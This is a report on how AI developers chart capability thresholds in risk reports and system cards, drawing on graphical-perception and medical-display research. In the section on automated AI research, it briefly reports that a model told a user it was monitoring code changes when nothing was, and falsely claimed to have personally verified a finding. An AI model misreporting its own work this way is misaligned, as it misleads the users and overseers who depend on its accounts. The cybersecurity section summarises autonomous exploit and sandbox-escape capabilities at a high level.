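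The results also depended on the data. Kim and Heer found that scatterplots with coloured categories worked well for comparing individual points, but became poor for summaries as the number of categories grew. Real datasets are usually larger than the pairs of values behind the ranking. *VizNet* (2019) compiled more than 31 million datasets, typically with 17 records and three variables, and drew on them to rerun Kim and Heer's experiment.

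Area caught the eye best in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. Participants answered correctly about 92% of the time when the odd mark differed in size. Hue came close behind, and length did only moderately well. These figures are probably upper limits, because people knew what kind of difference to look for and all the other marks were identical. Still, they support using hue to draw attention to a score above an alert line and position to show the score itself. Varying the colour of a line had little effect on how well people judged its length, so colouring a bar probably wouldn't make it harder to read.

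### The case against ranking

These reversals might only call for a separate ranking for each task, but some researchers think there is a more basic problem with ranking. In *Why Shouldn't All Charts Be Scatter Plots?*, Bertini, Correll and Franconeri (2020) take the ranking to its extreme and conclude that every chart should be a dot plot or scatterplot, because position is the most precise encoding. They call this a caricature, but say they struggle to teach the ranking without some form of it.

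They argue that precision is often not the goal. People say that today is hotter than yesterday, or that a project is over budget, more often than they say by how much. They listed 14 tasks that chart readers perform, but had no existing study to cite for judging which value is bigger or for where a reader would place a threshold between low and high values. For seeing the big picture in a grid of 72 numbers, they preferred a heatmap, which shows values by colour, but they based this on looking at the alternatives rather than on an experiment.

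Charts also have to suit the idea they convey. In a study that Bertini and colleagues describe, people who saw two data points as bars described a comparison between separate things, while people who saw the same two points joined by a line described a trend. A developer choosing between bars and a line for three successive models therefore influences what readers take the scores to mean, and the ranking is irrelevant to that choice.

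Precise, clean charts may even do harm. Bertini and colleagues cite scholars who think that a minimalist layout can give data an undeserved air of authority and objectivity. On a threshold chart, a dot exactly eight points below a crisp line could persuade a board member that the company knows how far its model is from being dangerous.

*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, an August 2026 paper by Khairi Reda and colleagues, makes the most radical objection, and its subtitle calls for an end to graphical perception studies. The ranking assumes that people read a chart by turning each height or colour back into a number. Reda and colleagues reply that the eye receives an image, whose appearance depends on the encoding, the data and small design choices such as whether points are filled or hollow. The same encoding can therefore be easy to read in one chart and hard in another. Since there are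 far too many combinations to test, they see no prospect of fixing the theory with more experiments.

Their main example is the rainbow colour scale, which researchers have condemned for decades because hues have no natural order from low to high. In one experiment, participants saw four maps of simulated data and had to find the odd one out. They did best with the rainbow scale and worst with the single-hue blue scale that experts would recommend. Reda and colleagues think the rainbow helped because it divides a smooth surface into visible bands. In a second experiment, participants again did best with the rainbow when the odd map differed in its overall distribution, but they did best with the blue scale when the difference was a small local feature, although the task and the type of data were the same.

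Scatterplots and line charts both use position, but the review by McColeman and colleagues reports that people judged correlation most precisely with scatterplots and least precisely with line charts. An encoding can also fail because two different values look the same, as happened with the tilted segments in their own experiment. A segment turned through 180 degrees looks exactly like one that hasn't turned, so the largest possible value was indistinguishable from zero. For that value, nearly half of the responses left the segment where it started.

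### Which ranks hold, and for what

The objections are strong against a single ranking for all purposes but weaker against using position in a simple threshold chart. Reda and colleagues point out that people looking at a scatterplot rarely care about any one point, and their examples are mostly maps and clouds of points, where readers look for patterns. But someone reading a threshold chart does care about one point. Reda and colleagues also agree that people can't reliably recover quantities from hue. Their proposed alternative, software that models human vision and takes the image as input, is at an early stage. They show that it can predict how people judge correlation in scatterplots, which is far from predicting whether an official will read an alert line correctly.

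But they are right that an untested chart may fail for reasons that no ranking would predict, as the misplaced dots in the 1984 charts show. The practical answer is for developers to test the few designs they intend to publish. At Heer and Bostock's rates, paying 50 people to judge 70 charts costs about $175. Pay should be higher now, and officials are harder to recruit than online workers, but testing would still cost very little compared with evaluating a frontier model.

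For ratio judgements on simple charts, position on a common scale is consistently more accurate than other encodings, including area. Its advantage over the next-best chart is often only a couple of percentage points, and about a quarter of people do better with another encoding. Neither length nor angle is reliably more accurate than the other. A common scale is probably better than nonaligned scales, but the size of the advantage varies between experiments. Colour is poor for reading values, although its exact rank near the bottom is uncertain.

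People make very few mistakes in above-or-below judgements with any of the spatial encodings tested when the values are far apart, but these experiments give no reliable ranking of the encodings for values close together. The Cleveland and McGill ranking doesn't hold for comparing averages, remembering several values or noticing an unusual mark, and colour or area can work better than position or length for some of these tasks.

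## What developers and regulators now publish

How much the ranking matters for risk reports depends on what readers have to judge in them. In a small sample of documents from 2025 and 2026, developers drew some thresholds on charts, gave others only in the text, and sometimes gave a verdict in words instead of a threshold. Every line drawn on the charts marks an indicator benchmark rather than a capability threshold, and the developers' most important verdicts rest mainly on evidence they described in words.

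### The sample and its limits

The sample includes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers all the company's models together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and its *Safety overview* (2026) is a short summary released with the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is included only to show how the company reaches a verdict.

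This sample is too small to show how common any kind of display is, and nearly all the charts come from Anthropic. A threshold counts as drawn only if the caption describes a line or shading for it, so the classification would miss a line the caption doesn't mention. The sample doesn't include OpenAI's full system card for Astra or Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.

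The sample also leaves out government publications, including the UK AI Security Institute's trends report and the International AI Safety Report. It also leaves out the report by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which uses green, yellow and red zones, a kind of display that the sample lacks. If a chart shows only a zone's colour, readers can tell which zone a model is in but not how close it is to the next.

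### Lines, numbers and verdicts

The table classifies the main displays by where readers find the threshold and what they must then judge. "None" in the uncertainty column means the caption mentions no error bars, intervals or repeated runs.

| Source and model | Display | Threshold | Uncertainty | Judgement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Two long virology tasks | Drawn: dashed line at 0.80 | None | Above or below |
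| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Virology questions with images | Text: experts' average, 0.221 | 95% intervals | Read a value and compare it with the text |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | RNA design and prediction | Drawn: shading for human performance | One dot per run | Above or below |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Predictions about altered virus shells | Drawn: dashed line at an existing tool's score | Boxes and dots for eight runs | Above or below |
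| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Experts' ratings of the model's help | None; a rubric defines the grades | One dot per expert | Combine conflicting ratings |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tests for known biological weapons | Text | None | Read values and compare them with the text |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tests of finding and exploiting software flaws | None | None | Compare models |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Automation of AI research | Verdict | In words | Weigh an argument |
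| OpenAI, Astra | Cybersecurity | Verdict | None stated for the verdict | Weigh an argument |

It can be hard to tell from a chart whether a score is above or below a line. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of the virology tasks, just above the dashed line at 0.80. On an axis ten centimetres tall that runs from 0 to 1, the top of its bar would be one millimetre above the line. Cleveland and McGill never tested readers on values this close. Printing the score would show which side of the line it is on, but not whether the model would stay there if Anthropic ran the test again.

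This line, though, belongs to CB-1, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help for people with basic technical training. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed this threshold, so as a precaution it treats recent models as if they had and applies the safeguards. Because Anthropic had already decided what to do about a score above the line, a board member who studied the one-millimetre gap would learn almost nothing about the decision to release the model.

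In the chart with 95% intervals, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology questions, more than two and a half times the experts' average of 0.221, so no plausible error bar would reach the threshold. The intervals are more useful for comparing models, but they are calculated from repeated trials and don't show how changing the test would affect the scores. On the current version of the test, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. On the older version, Opus 5 was ahead, with 0.59 to 0.56. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but readers who saw only one version might.

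Thresholds in the text can also change without attracting much notice. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. In May, Anthropic defined "high concern" as evading every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. In September, it required a model to meet all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens on every method. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen. A reader who looked up "high concern" in the older card would apply the wrong standard to the new model. Anthropic doubts that the test meaningfully indicates whether the designs would work biologically, and plans to retire it.

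The dots on the RNA charts show individual runs, which is a good way to convey how much a model's performance varies. But Anthropic doesn't plot the runs that scored below the median human participant. Each model had eight attempts, so readers have to count the dots to find out whether any are missing. Those who don't may think a model is more consistent than it is.

### Stacked bars without a threshold

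The cybersecurity charts for Opus 4.8 show no threshold, but reading them requires judgements that Cleveland and McGill studied. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in open-source software. In its chart, darker bars show how often a model reproduced the target flaw, and lighter bars show the additional share of attempts that caused any other crash. The word "additional" suggests that the lighter bars sit on top of the darker ones. If so, readers can judge the darker bars by position but must judge the lighter ones by length, which would matter only if they needed to know the size of the lighter part.

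A bigger risk is that readers will look at the wrong bar. Anthropic plots two results for Opus 4.8, which reproduced 78.8% of the flaws without safeguards and 1.0% with them. The higher figure is evidence of what the model can do, so an official checking whether it has reached a capability threshold needs that one. An official worried about the version on sale may need the lower figure, which is evidence of what an ordinary user can get from the model, along with evidence about how easily people can get round the safeguards.

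The level of success a chart emphasises can also change how far apart two models seem. In a test that asked models to exploit crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.8 produced a full working exploit in 8.8% of trials, against 70.8% for Mythos Preview, an earlier but more capable model. That is a gap of 62 percentage points. If partial success also counts, the rates are 68.8% and 86.8%, and the gap shrinks to 18 points. Both comparisons are accurate, and without a threshold readers have no basis for choosing between them.

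### Expert ratings and an undrawn threshold

Anthropic's higher biological threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. The chart most directly related to this threshold shows expert opinion. Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means its insights are comparable to a world-leading expert's.

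Each dot on the chart is one expert's rating. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists considered the model's help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, but the third gave it 0. If the two favourable ratings were 3s, as the wording suggests, the chemists' average would be 2, a rating none of them chose. A bar showing the average would hide this disagreement, so dots are better here, though readers still have to decide how much weight to give the 0.

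No expert in these exercises has given any model a 4. The description of that grade sounds much like CB-2, but Anthropic doesn't say that a 4 would cross the threshold, or how many experts would have to give one. Anthropic bases its judgment that Mythos 5.1 falls short on weaknesses that reviewers described, including a lack of new ideas, overoptimistic plans and guesses presented without caveats. The company considers its automated tests necessary but not sufficient. It also gave the model the wider biology safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5, although it judged both models below CB-2.

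Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the next model hasn't crossed CB-2 either, but asks what higher number would have changed the verdict. Teams used Mythos 5.2 in a planning exercise, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Even if a chart showed both measures clearly, readers couldn't judge the distance to the threshold, because Anthropic hasn't placed it on either scale.

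### From daily use to a verdict on AI research

Test scores played only a small part in Anthropic's decision that Opus 4.8 hadn't reached its threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic once relied on automated research tasks, but recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them, so it no longer reports the scores. Instead, it compared Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to be below the threshold. Opus 4.8 scored between its predecessor and Mythos Preview on a combined capability index. Anthropic therefore carried over its earlier conclusions and didn't survey its staff again.

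The most significant factor was employees' daily use of Opus 4.8, which didn't seem close to replacing a researcher or engineer, especially a senior one. The company supported this with five examples of failures that staff had flagged in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. In one, the model repeatedly told a user that it was monitoring code changes when nothing was monitoring them. In another, it said it had personally verified which AI model had written some transcripts, but it had checked only side details and its answer was wrong.

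Daily use probably shows better than a benchmark whether a model can do someone's job. But outsiders can't check the staff's impressions, and five examples picked to illustrate failure don't show how often the model fails. A chart of the failure rate would help, particularly if it also showed the rate for human researchers on similar work. Without that comparison, readers couldn't tell whether one serious failure per hundred sessions was disqualifying or better than the human average.

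Anthropic accepts that these failures don't rule out the other way of reaching the threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, because a model with major weaknesses could still speed up research dramatically. Acceleration is better suited to a threshold chart because it has a numerical threshold. In September, Anthropic reported that it saw no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. The company redacted many of the measures behind this conclusion from its public risk report because they are sensitive. It was also less confident in its low risk rating than it had been in earlier reports, partly because it was seeing early signs of possible acceleration.

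Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's verdict on this threshold for Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. On a chart with a line at 2, the estimate would be a dot just below the line, with a range extending well above it. Readers who saw only the dot would probably conclude that Anthropic was under the threshold, but they would be much less sure if they also saw the range. METR's estimate may also not measure the same thing as Anthropic's criterion, because research can speed up without the capabilities of new models improving at the same rate. Labeling the axis with the quantity being measured would therefore matter as much as showing the range.

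### Astra's perfect score

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model can reach this level by finding previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and developing working exploits (methods of attack that use those flaws), all without human intervention. It can also qualify by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

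On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, Astra scored 100%. Anthropic describes the benchmark as 41 since-patched flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript and other code. Models earn up to 16 points for the abilities they demonstrate. In May, Mythos Preview averaged 9.9 points in Anthropic's better set-up, or about 62% of the maximum. OpenAI may have run the test differently, but in about three months the benchmark seems to have gone from useful for comparing the best models to too easy for one of them.

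The perfect score is weak evidence that Astra is at the Critical level. Once a model gets everything right, the test can't show whether it barely managed the hardest tasks or could have done far harder ones. ExploitBench also gives models known flaws, whereas the threshold is about finding unknown ones. A model may also have seen some of the flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently.

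On the new test, Astra managed to run its own code much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. These results are more informative than the perfect score, but the test is small, covering only 20 flaws. If each flaw counted once, a score of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 22 points either way.

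The strongest evidence came from expert-led assessments. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into an attack that began when the browser opened a file, escaped its protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The model also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. These demonstrations closely match the kind of ability the threshold describes. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes only one browser and one operating system, so the verdict still required a judgement about how far these successes would generalise.

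A chart of the benchmark scores could therefore give readers the right answer for a poor reason. It could also mislead them about who can use these abilities. OpenAI's results are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not the default version. The company is offering that access for defensive security work.

The shorter safety overview avoids these problems by leaving out the cyber scores. It begins by stating that Astra meets the Critical threshold, then explains this in plain language. For an official with five minutes, this may be the most useful display in the sample. But the explanation is looser than the formal threshold. It replaces "hardened real-world critical systems" with "well-protected systems" and adds that the model needs "the right tools and access". The overview also doesn't show how close the decision was or what evidence would have changed it.

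Anthropic has handled saturated tests differently. It stopped reporting its AI research tasks once they became too easy for its models. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people. That conclusion is reasonable given the test's flaws, but a reader who saw only a chart with the score inside a marked band would probably have concluded that the model had reached the threshold.

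### Verdicts without a scale

Google also considers more than test scores when it judges risk, feeding early-warning evaluations into a broader analysis of the model before explicitly deciding whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). The Gemini 3 Pro report covers four kinds of risk in this framework: weapons, cybersecurity, automated AI research and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

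In April 2026, Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels for some risks, alongside its existing Critical Capability Levels. A chart of one of these risks could now need an alert line and two capability levels, and readers would have to know what Google does at each one.

Written verdicts avoid that clutter, but readers can easily miss a small change in wording. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Mythos 5. The summary had described alignment risk as "low", while the full analysis rated it "very low". By September, the company had raised its assessment from very low to low, after incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain. Someone who read the uncorrected summary in June and the new one in September would have seen "low" both times and missed the change.

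In its August risk report, Anthropic makes its case on misalignment in eight main claims, with qualifiers such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". The Cleveland and McGill ranking doesn't help with these qualifiers. Anthropic could mark the current and previous ratings on a scale, which would make a change of one step obvious. But equal spacing would suggest equal differences in risk, which the words don't support.

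### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 requires the large developers it covers to explain their thresholds. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define levels of risk and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, including why they consider the risk acceptable. The public may get only a summary. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both regimes, and assesses its models against that framework and its own policy together.

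Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU code appears to specify how developers should display a threshold. Developers can apparently present it as a line on a chart, a number in the text or a verdict, and choose whether to add error bars to a chart. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a deceptive chart. It is less likely to cover an accurate chart that non-specialists misread, for example by mistaking a line that marks something else for the capability threshold.

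## Experiments on judging a value against a line, band or colour

Most research on judging whether a value is above or below a threshold comes from medicine, equipment monitoring and risk management. The experiments suggest that a line or a change of colour makes this judgement fairly easy, but that readers' sense of danger depends heavily on the information the chart includes about the line.

### When precision matters

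The ratio judgements that Cleveland and McGill studied depend on the size of both values. If a chart has a threshold line, the reader can tell whether a score is above or below the threshold by checking whether its mark passes the line, without judging the size of either value. Without a line, the reader has to work out the score, find the threshold in the text or in another mark, and remember one while looking at the other.

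How often readers put a score on the wrong side of a threshold depends on how far the score is from it. Suppose the errors in readers' estimates are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. Readers will put a score that is d points below the threshold above it whenever they overestimate it by more than d points, which happens with probability 1 − Φ(d/4), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With a threshold of 70, they would put a score of 68 above it about 31% of the time, but a score of 62 only about 2% of the time.

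An encoding that halved the error would cut the first figure to 16%. Greater precision would reduce misplacements of the score of 62 by two percentage points at most, and would make no difference for a score of 40. If readers also had to estimate the threshold from a separate mark, with the same imprecision, the two errors would combine to 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. Readers would then misplace the first score 36% of the time and the score of 62 about 8% of the time. So precision matters most near the threshold, which is also where a drawn line helps most.

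Reading a value from a patch of colour is much less precise. When Lee and colleagues removed the axes, the typical error for colour saturation was about 15 points. If the standard deviation of readers' errors were that large, they would put even the score of 62 above the alert level about 30% of the time.

Printed numbers remove this kind of error, but some people struggle to compare them. In *Numeracy and Literacy Independently Predict Patients' Ability to Identify Out-of-Range Test Results* (Zikmund-Fisher, Exe and Witteman, 2014), participants imagined that they had diabetes and were reading a table of their blood test results. The table gave the standard range for each result but didn't mark which results were high or low. People with weaker numeracy or literacy were less able to spot the results outside the range.

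The distance between a value and a threshold can be hard to judge even when the chart shows both. In *Gridlines Mitigate Sine Illusion in Line Charts* (2024), people compared the vertical gap between two lines at two points in time. They did worse than chance when the smaller gap was more than about 70% of the larger, because they judged the distance between the lines at a slant instead of vertically. With gridlines, they began to struggle only at about 80%. The gap may be easier to judge when one of the lines is a flat threshold, but gridlines are a simple precaution on a chart of successive models approaching a threshold.

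### Grey bands and coloured points

In *The Now and Then*, Purdue, Bertini and Tory (2026) directly tested how people judge whether a value is above or below a limit. They asked people to imagine monitoring 16 machines in a factory. Each machine had its own small line chart and was supposed to produce between 30 and 70 widgets a minute. Some designs showed this range as a light grey band. Others had no band but coloured points above the range orange and points below it blue. The researchers analysed answers from 47 people, who each used every design.

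With a plain chart and a grey band, participants took about 16 seconds to find all the machines that were currently out of range. Colour made them 11% faster. When the latest point also grew or shrank with its value, they were 32% to 34% faster than with the plain band. Accuracy didn't differ significantly. In a task about the machines' history, however, participants made more mistakes with bands, especially when a machine had left the range twice.

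Colour made no significant difference when participants looked up the current value of one named machine. Every design printed that value, so once participants had found the right chart, they could compare the number with 30 and 70. An official looking at one score and one line is in a similar position, so colour would probably add little. It could help more on a page with a dozen tests, where the official first has to find the scores that have passed their thresholds.

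Colour should probably go on the mark rather than behind it. In *Designing Dynamic Stacked Bar Charts for Alarm Semantic Levels*, coloured bars and coloured labels both made people faster and more accurate, while a coloured background had no significant effect on speed or accuracy.

*Home blood pressure data visualization for the management of hypertension* reports that, during design work, patients and doctors found coloured out-of-range points distracting or unnecessary, although patients strongly preferred a coloured band for the goal range. These opinions don't measure how well anyone read the chart, but they fit the factory result, since each patient saw a single chart, where a point's position already showed whether it was too high.

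### Laboratory results

Patients who read their own test results online have a problem much like an official's. They see an unfamiliar number and a reference range, and have to decide how worried to be. In *Graphics help patients distinguish between urgent and non-urgent deviations*, Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2017) showed 1,620 American adults hypothetical results from three blood tests. Each person saw a result slightly outside the standard range for each test, and then a much more extreme one.

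One group saw a table with the result and the standard range. The other three saw the result on a horizontal number line. The simplest line was grey with a green section for the standard range. Another had coloured blocks with labels such as "borderline high", and the third had colours that changed gradually with distance from the standard range. Participants rated how alarming and how urgent each result was, from 1 to 6, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

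The table worked poorly for ALT, a blood test used to check the liver. Of the people who saw the table, 56% gave exactly the same rating to a result of 80, which isn't urgent, and a result of 360, which is. Only 15% of those who saw the gradual colours did so. Table readers were too alarmed by the lower result rather than complacent about the higher one, apparently because the table showed only that both were abnormal.

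*Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results* (Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) reports a companion experiment that tested a second marker on the simple grey line. This "harm anchor" stood well outside the standard range, at 160 for ALT, and was labelled "Many doctors are not concerned until here". The table below combines the ALT results from both papers. The last column gives the share of people who would ask for the first available appointment or go to a hospital after seeing the result of 80.

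| Display | Urgency of 80 | Urgency of 360 | Would seek care promptly at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | 4.90 | 5.26 | 73% |
| Simple line | 4.00 | 5.44 | 56% |
| Coloured blocks | 3.97 | 5.35 | 58% |
| Gradual colours | 3.56 | 5.39 | 48% |
| Simple line with harm anchor | 3.08 | 5.32 | 35% |

The harm anchor reduced alarm about the mild result more than any colour scheme did, and hardly changed the ratings of the extreme one. The anchor showed readers what the result's position on the simple line meant. The Cleveland and McGill ranking can't explain the anchor's effect, because the line shows the result by position in the same way with or without it.

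The effect was smaller for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, and almost absent for platelet counts. The researchers suggest that anchors help most when results can move far outside the standard range before they become dangerous. For platelets, even a fairly small departure from the range matters.

The two papers also aren't independent, because the researchers collected all the data at the same time and the 2018 paper reuses the three number-line groups from the first. All the patients were imaginary. Results from other studies are less consistent. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, a systematic review, found that the format never changed how people judged extreme results, but that they both overestimated and underestimated mild ones. In one study it covers, horizontal bars made people see more risk in low and borderline results than numbers or video did.

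### What to write on the line

An alert line on a benchmark chart is more like the edge of a standard range than a harm anchor, because crossing it only prompts a closer look. If officials react as the table readers did, they may treat scores of 71 and 95 as equally bad. The medical results suggest adding a second, higher line where serious danger begins.

That would be risky because an anchor reassures people about every result short of it, so it has to be in the right place. Doctors can disagree about where to put one for ALT, but they have long experience of what happens to patients. Developers usually don't know which benchmark score, if any, corresponds to a capability threshold. A line based on guesswork could lead a board to relax about a model that deserved more scrutiny.

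The experiment also did not test results just below the anchor. The mild ALT result was half the anchor's value, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers would feel equally relaxed about a result of 155, or about a model that scored one point below a developer's danger line.

Developers could more safely borrow the wording. With a label such as "we start a further review here", readers would learn what the existing line means without developers having to claim where harm begins. Because Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues always showed the extra line and its label together, we can't tell from their experiment how much of the benefit came from the words. Testing the same alert line with and without an explanation would be easy.

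Adding lines can also make a chart harder to interpret. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, another systematic review, describes a study by Scherer and colleagues in which people judged urgency more accurately when they saw only a goal range than when they also saw the standard range. The two ranges can conflict. In the 2014 experiment, the imaginary diabetes patients' previous blood-sugar result, 6.8%, met their goal of staying below 7% but was above the standard range, which ended at 6.4%. Officials could face a similar conflict when a chart shows an alert line, an expert's score and a previous model's score. If only one of those lines affects the developer's decision, it should be the most prominent, and the others may be unnecessary.

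### Risk matrices and uneven steps

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Governments and companies place each hazard in a cell so that decision-makers can compare them at a glance. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested these grids on 2,699 members of the British public in two experiments about flooding. Each step up an axis meant a fivefold increase, as on the likelihood scale in the UK's National Risk Register.

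In the first experiment, participants read a short text or saw one of three grids, with rectangular cells, square cells, or cells that grew towards the dangerous corner. They did well on basic questions such as which of two risks was more likely, averaging between 6.5 and 6.8 correct answers out of 8. They did much worse on 18 questions that depended on the size of the steps, averaging 7.6 with the standard grid and 7.2 with the text. Only the grid with growing cells beat the text by a statistically significant margin, and its average was just 7.75.

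The labels on the axes made a much larger difference. In the second experiment, half the participants saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and the rest saw the numbers 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. The average score was 7.6 with the first set of labels and 10.4 with the second. For questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, people could almost read the answer off the second set of labels. Those labels still had a clear advantage when the researchers excluded these questions.

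The small numbers make unequal steps look equal. On the scale that runs to 625, cutting a risk from the fifth level to the fourth removes 500 units, while cutting it from the second to the first removes 4. Someone who sees only "5 to 4" and "2 to 1" may think the two reductions are the same size.

Readers could easily make the same mistake with developers' capability levels, taking CB-1 and CB-2, Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for neighbouring steps on an even scale. The fix from the flood experiments won't work here, because nobody can say that one level is five times as dangerous as the other. A description next to each level would at least avoid implying equal steps. Readers who are used to a format may need less help. Participants with experience of risk matrices did comparatively well with the standard grid, and some officials will have used one for years.

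### Colour as a signal and as a boundary

Colour is low in the original ranking because people read amounts from it poorly, but with a traffic-light scale readers only have to recognise a category, and some evidence suggests this helps. *Information Presentation Features and Comprehensibility of Hospital Report Cards* surveyed users of ten websites that compare hospitals. On the sites that added traffic-light symbols to bar charts, 74% of users picked the hospital with the lowest risk-adjusted death rate, compared with 52% on the other sites. The sites differed in other ways, so the symbols may not explain the whole difference.

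*Examining the Impact of a Novel Blood Glucose Monitor* gives more direct evidence from 103 people with diabetes. Among the 31 with the weakest numeracy, 18 said they would act on high readings when the meter marked them with colour, compared with 13 when it didn't. Colour made no difference for the most numerate.

But colour turns a continuous scale into a few steps. Suppose a chart is green below 50, yellow from 50 to 69 and red from 70. A model that improves from 69 to 71 changes colour, but one that improves from 71 to 99 doesn't. A reader who remembers only the colours will think that the first change was important and that the second never happened. The coloured zones in the report by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI could have this effect.

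Readers may remember little more than the colours. *OSCAR* (2022), a paper on dividing data into categories, cites the cartographer Alan MacEachren's observation that people tend to retain only about three levels from a map (high, medium and low), so the boundaries between levels matter a great deal. *Exploropleth* (2025) presents a tool that maps the same data using 16 established methods of setting boundaries, and the resulting maps can look very different. A developer could likewise make the same scores look mostly yellow or mostly red by moving the boundaries.

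Colour boundaries may also affect which risks people choose to reduce. *Do Colored Cells in Risk Matrices Affect Decision-Making and Risk Perception?* (Proto, Recchia and colleagues, 2023) describes randomised experiments in which people put a value on ways of reducing risks. Participants sometimes favoured options that moved a risk into a different colour, even when another option was at least as good. On a benchmark chart with a colour boundary at 70, the same bias could favour a safeguard that lowers one score from 71 to 69 over one that lowers another from 95 to 75.

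This evidence is preliminary, and the effect didn't appear consistently when the researchers looked separately at risks with different levels of impact. In the Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet written while the paper was under review, the Cambridge team presented the bias with fewer reservations and advised against colour in matrices meant to inform people. In the published paper, the team made an exception, noting that colour may be useful when the aim is to prompt action at a set level of severity. On a threshold chart, if crossing 70 obliges a developer to add safeguards, then 69 and 71 have different consequences, and a change of colour represents that correctly. The change would be misleading if the developer had picked 70 only because it was a round number.

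The bias was stronger among highly numerate people, whereas the glucose meter's colours helped people with weak numeracy. If both findings carry over to AI, a board of financiers and engineers would gain the least from coloured zones and be the most likely to overreact to their edges. But the two studies used very different tasks, and neither included board members.

People who design coloured scales make mistakes too. According to a brief from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, most of the papers in one review of oil-industry risk matrices assigned colours inconsistently. Some cells marked red, for "unacceptable", were less risky than cells marked yellow. Shade can also mislead readers. In one experiment, people underestimated wildfire risk on maps that showed risk levels by transparency. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (2025), a follow-up, reports evidence that people take darker colours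 to mean more risk. A pale red warning zone might therefore look milder than its designer intended.

There is less reason to worry that red itself alarms people. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion* reviews many experiments on whether seeing red makes people do worse on a later task. Of 50 results in the main group, 28 showed no effect and 7 were mixed.

### Readers who can't tell the colours apart

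A scale from green through yellow to red is hard to read for some of the people it is meant to warn. About 8% of men of northern European descent, and fewer than 1% of women, have difficulty telling red from green. At those rates, a board of six men and four women has about a 40% chance of including at least one person with this difficulty.

Colour-vision deficiency may also affect experimental results. In *Science in a Blink* (2024), people judged the average value of a coloured field. They did better with scales of a few distinct hues than with shades of grey, but no better with a rainbow scale than with grey. The researchers suggest that some participants had trouble seeing the rainbow scale's colours.

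Orange and blue are a safer pair, and the blood-pressure chart uses them for that reason. Its first version was all grey, so that people could print it without losing information. Purdue and colleagues also used orange and blue, but matched them in brightness, which would make them hard to distinguish on a black-and-white printout. Readers could still tell which values were too high, because those points were higher on the page.

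Repeating information in a second form helps readers when the first one fails. Purdue and colleagues note that studies of this repetition have had mixed results, but that combining colour with shape has worked most consistently for showing categories. Results from the hospital websites hint that shape can also work without colour. On the one site that added thumb symbols to its bar charts, 73% of users found the hospital with the lowest death rate, almost the same share as on the sites with traffic lights.

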